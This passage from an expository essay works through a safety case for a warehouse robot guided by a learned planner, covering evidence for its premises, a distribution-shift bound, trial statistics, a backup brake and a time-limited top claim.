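Domain knowledge can support only part of the limits premise. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro argues that known physics completely covers everyday events. Others answer that engineers can rarely work upwards from the fundamental laws, and usually rely on measurements of the materials they are using. The safety case needs both the physics and the measurements. If the wheels lock, the robot's stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.2 metres per second and a coefficient of 0.2, that is 37 centimetres, within the 40 centimetres that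 the safety case allows for braking, but at 0.1 it is 73 centimetres. The engineers don't need to test the formula, but the coefficient depends on the floor, and they know it only on the days when somebody measures it.

The state premise is weaker than it looks, because a variable can affect the risk of collision without changing the position error. If a box sticks out 35 centimetres from its shelf, the robot could follow its predicted path to within a centimetre and still hit the box. The count of position errors would look normal, so the first evidence would come from the bumper.

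### Premises with several grounds

The similarity premise rests on more than one kind of evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into seven families, including tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from operation. They expect these families to overlap in real safety cases and see nothing wrong with that.

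Overlap does no harm in a catalogue of evidence. In a list of premises, though, the label "mixed" would tell a reviewer very little. The engineers can instead divide the premise until each part has one main ground:

- **Wear on the wheels and floor multiplies the errors by at most 2.5.** This rests on domain knowledge about the maintenance limits and on the wheel trial, in which the errors grew by half.
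- **The planner's choice of routes adds little error.** This rests on the argument that the routes share their main causes of error, and on a trial with the planner in charge.
- **Nothing else important changes.** This rests on argument alone.

The premise is true only if all three of its parts are true, so it is no better founded than its weakest part. The table therefore lists its ground as "mainly argument", although some measurements support two of the parts.

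Dividing the premise also shows where more work would help. While another wheel trial would add support to the part that is already strongest, more runs with the planner in charge would strengthen the part about routes and might show that the argument about shared causes is wrong.

The verifier's formal proof assumes the five premises, so it isn't a ground for any of them. It supports only the step from those premises to the conclusion that a given plan keeps clear of the shelves.

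### A limit on how much the runs may differ

Exact exchangeability would require errors in service to follow the same distribution as errors in calibration. The similarity premise instead sets a limit, d, on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under them. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, this distance is 0.02.

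For the robot, a distance of at most 0.02 would be guaranteed if 98% of runs in service followed the calibration pattern exactly and the other 2% were different in any way at all. The miss rate follows in four steps:

1. Imagine one more run under calibration conditions. It is exchangeable with the 999 calibration runs, so its score exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 0.01, averaged over possible calibration sets.
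2. Now take any particular set of 999 runs. The bound is then a fixed number, and "the score exceeds this number" is a single event.
3. If the distance is at most d, this event is at most d more probable for a run in service than for the imagined run.
4. Step 3 applies to every calibration set, so it also applies to the average. The miss rate in service is therefore at most 0.01 + d.

The limit must hold whichever 999 scores the engineers recorded. If the planner uses the 12-centimetre bound to decide how closely it can pass a shelf, a low bound would lead to tighter routes and perhaps larger errors. The engineers should therefore fix the planner's safety margin in advance.

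The distance alone is also a poor measure of wear. Suppose worn wheels increase every error by half. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, a common pattern with many small values and a few large ones, the distance is about 0.15, far above 0.02, although the robot still has plenty of clearance. The similarity premise therefore sets aside changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5, which the clearance can absorb. The limit of 0.01 + d then applies to errors above 30 centimetres.

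The engineers could have assumed only that the probability of a miss rises by at most d. This weaker premise is enough for the derivation, but it almost repeats the conclusion. With a limit on the distance, a reviewer at least knows to look for kinds of runs that never happened during calibration.

If the company can tolerate an error above 30 centimetres in 3% of runs, d may be at most 0.02. Distances of this kind add up, so the engineers can divide the 0.02, for example by allowing 0.01 for the planner's choices and 0.01 for everything else. They could enforce the planner's share by letting it depart from the staff's routes in only one run in 100, chosen in advance at random. Those departures would add at most 0.01 to the distance, however badly they went. The engineers reject this rule because it would make the planner nearly useless, so they have to rely on argument and a trial.

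Suppose they are 95% sure that the distance is at most 0.02, and assume the worst if it isn't. By the formula for doubt about an assumption, the overall bound is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05, or 0.0785. This is more than twice the tolerable rate, even though the engineers met the target of 0.03 on their own premise. The bound also treats the other four premises as certain. A 1% doubt about the records could raise it to 0.0882.

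The engineers would have to justify a smaller limit than d = 0.02. At that value the guarantee already uses the whole allowance of 0.03, so any doubt about the limit, however small, takes the total over 0.03. With d at 0.01, they would need to be about 99% sure of the limit.

A better option is to rely less on the world model to prevent collisions. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller can take over from an advanced one. The verifier only checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, so it doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe over the whole run. For the robot, the backup could be a brake with its own distance sensor, and the planner would keep control only while the robot could still stop before the nearest shelf.

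If the brake prevents a collision in at least four out of five runs where the position error exceeds 30 centimetres, whatever the cause of the error, the bound on collisions is 0.0785/5, or about 1.6%. The robot would then meet the 3% target without any improvement in the similarity premise. The safety case would rely more on the limits premise, because a slippery floor could both cause the large error and lengthen the braking distance. But the limits premise is a better one to rely on, because domain knowledge and weekly measurements support it.

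### Ninety-nine runs without a miss

Instead of arguing for similarity, the engineers might test the robot with the planner choosing its routes. Suppose they replace the shelves with foam blocks and see no error above 30 centimetres in 99 runs. If the true rate of such errors were 3% or more and the runs were independent, the probability of seeing none would be at most 0.97⁹⁹, or about 0.049. The trial therefore supports a rate below 3% at 95% confidence, which 98 runs would not quite have done.

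The calculation needs two premises of its own, one of which is that the runs are independent. Suppose the trial lasted three days, with 33 runs a day, and each day's weather makes all the runs fail or lets them all succeed. If 3% of days are bad, the long-run miss rate is 3%, but the probability of a trial with no misses is 0.97³, or about 0.91. The 99 runs would then count as only three independent observations, and the engineers would need 99 days without a miss to support the same claim.

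The other premise is that future runs will resemble the trial. No trial can test this, and neither could the calibration runs. So the trial, which was meant to replace a premise about similarity, still depends on one.

The trial is still worth doing because the new premise is easier to believe than the old one. The planner chose the routes in the trial and will choose them in service, so the engineers no longer have to argue about how its choices differ from the staff's. They still have to assume that foam blocks, a few days of weather and the jobs in the trial represent ordinary working conditions.

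The trial provides less evidence about d itself. Suppose 2% of runs in service will be of a new, dangerous kind. Even if the 99 trial runs are independent draws from the same mixture, the probability that none of them is of that kind is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. If the new kind arises only in winter and the trial took place in June, that probability is 100%.

The engineers could present the trial and the error bound as two lines of support for the same claim. A reviewer should not treat them as independent, since both fail if conditions change after the robot enters service.

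### A top claim with its conditions

"The robot will not hit the shelves" would be a misleading top claim, because it hides everything in the two tables. Lee and colleagues list "constraint-based" claims as one of three types of claim for AI systems, and the robot's engineers need a claim whose constraints are part of its wording. It could read:

*On the present floor, with the present version of the planner, and until 30 June, the probability that the robot hits a shelf on its next run is at most 0.03, averaged over possible calibration sets, provided that:*

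- *the logs and calculations are correct (tested);*
- *the calibration runs were exchangeable apart from wear (tested for drift, but not confirmed);*
- *speed, load and friction stay within the stated limits (domain knowledge, with monitoring);*
- *errors in service differ in distribution from calibration errors by at most 0.02, apart from changes that multiply them by at most 2.5 (mainly argument, with a trial of 99 runs);*
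- *the system records and uses every variable that matters to collisions, including the positions of the shelves (argument alone).*

The 0.03 figure leaves out the backup brake, which the engineers could account for with its own premise. They should report the 0.0785 figure separately and name the people who chose 95% as the confidence in the similarity premise. A reviewer who is only 90% sure of that premise can then replace 0.0785 with 0.127 and still use the rest of the safety case.

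The end date follows a suggestion that Ammann quotes from the 2024 proposal, to approve a system for a limited time and then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. If nobody has checked the conditions by 30 June, the robot stays parked. This limits how long the company can rely on the conditions without checking them, but doesn't make them any more likely to hold before that date.
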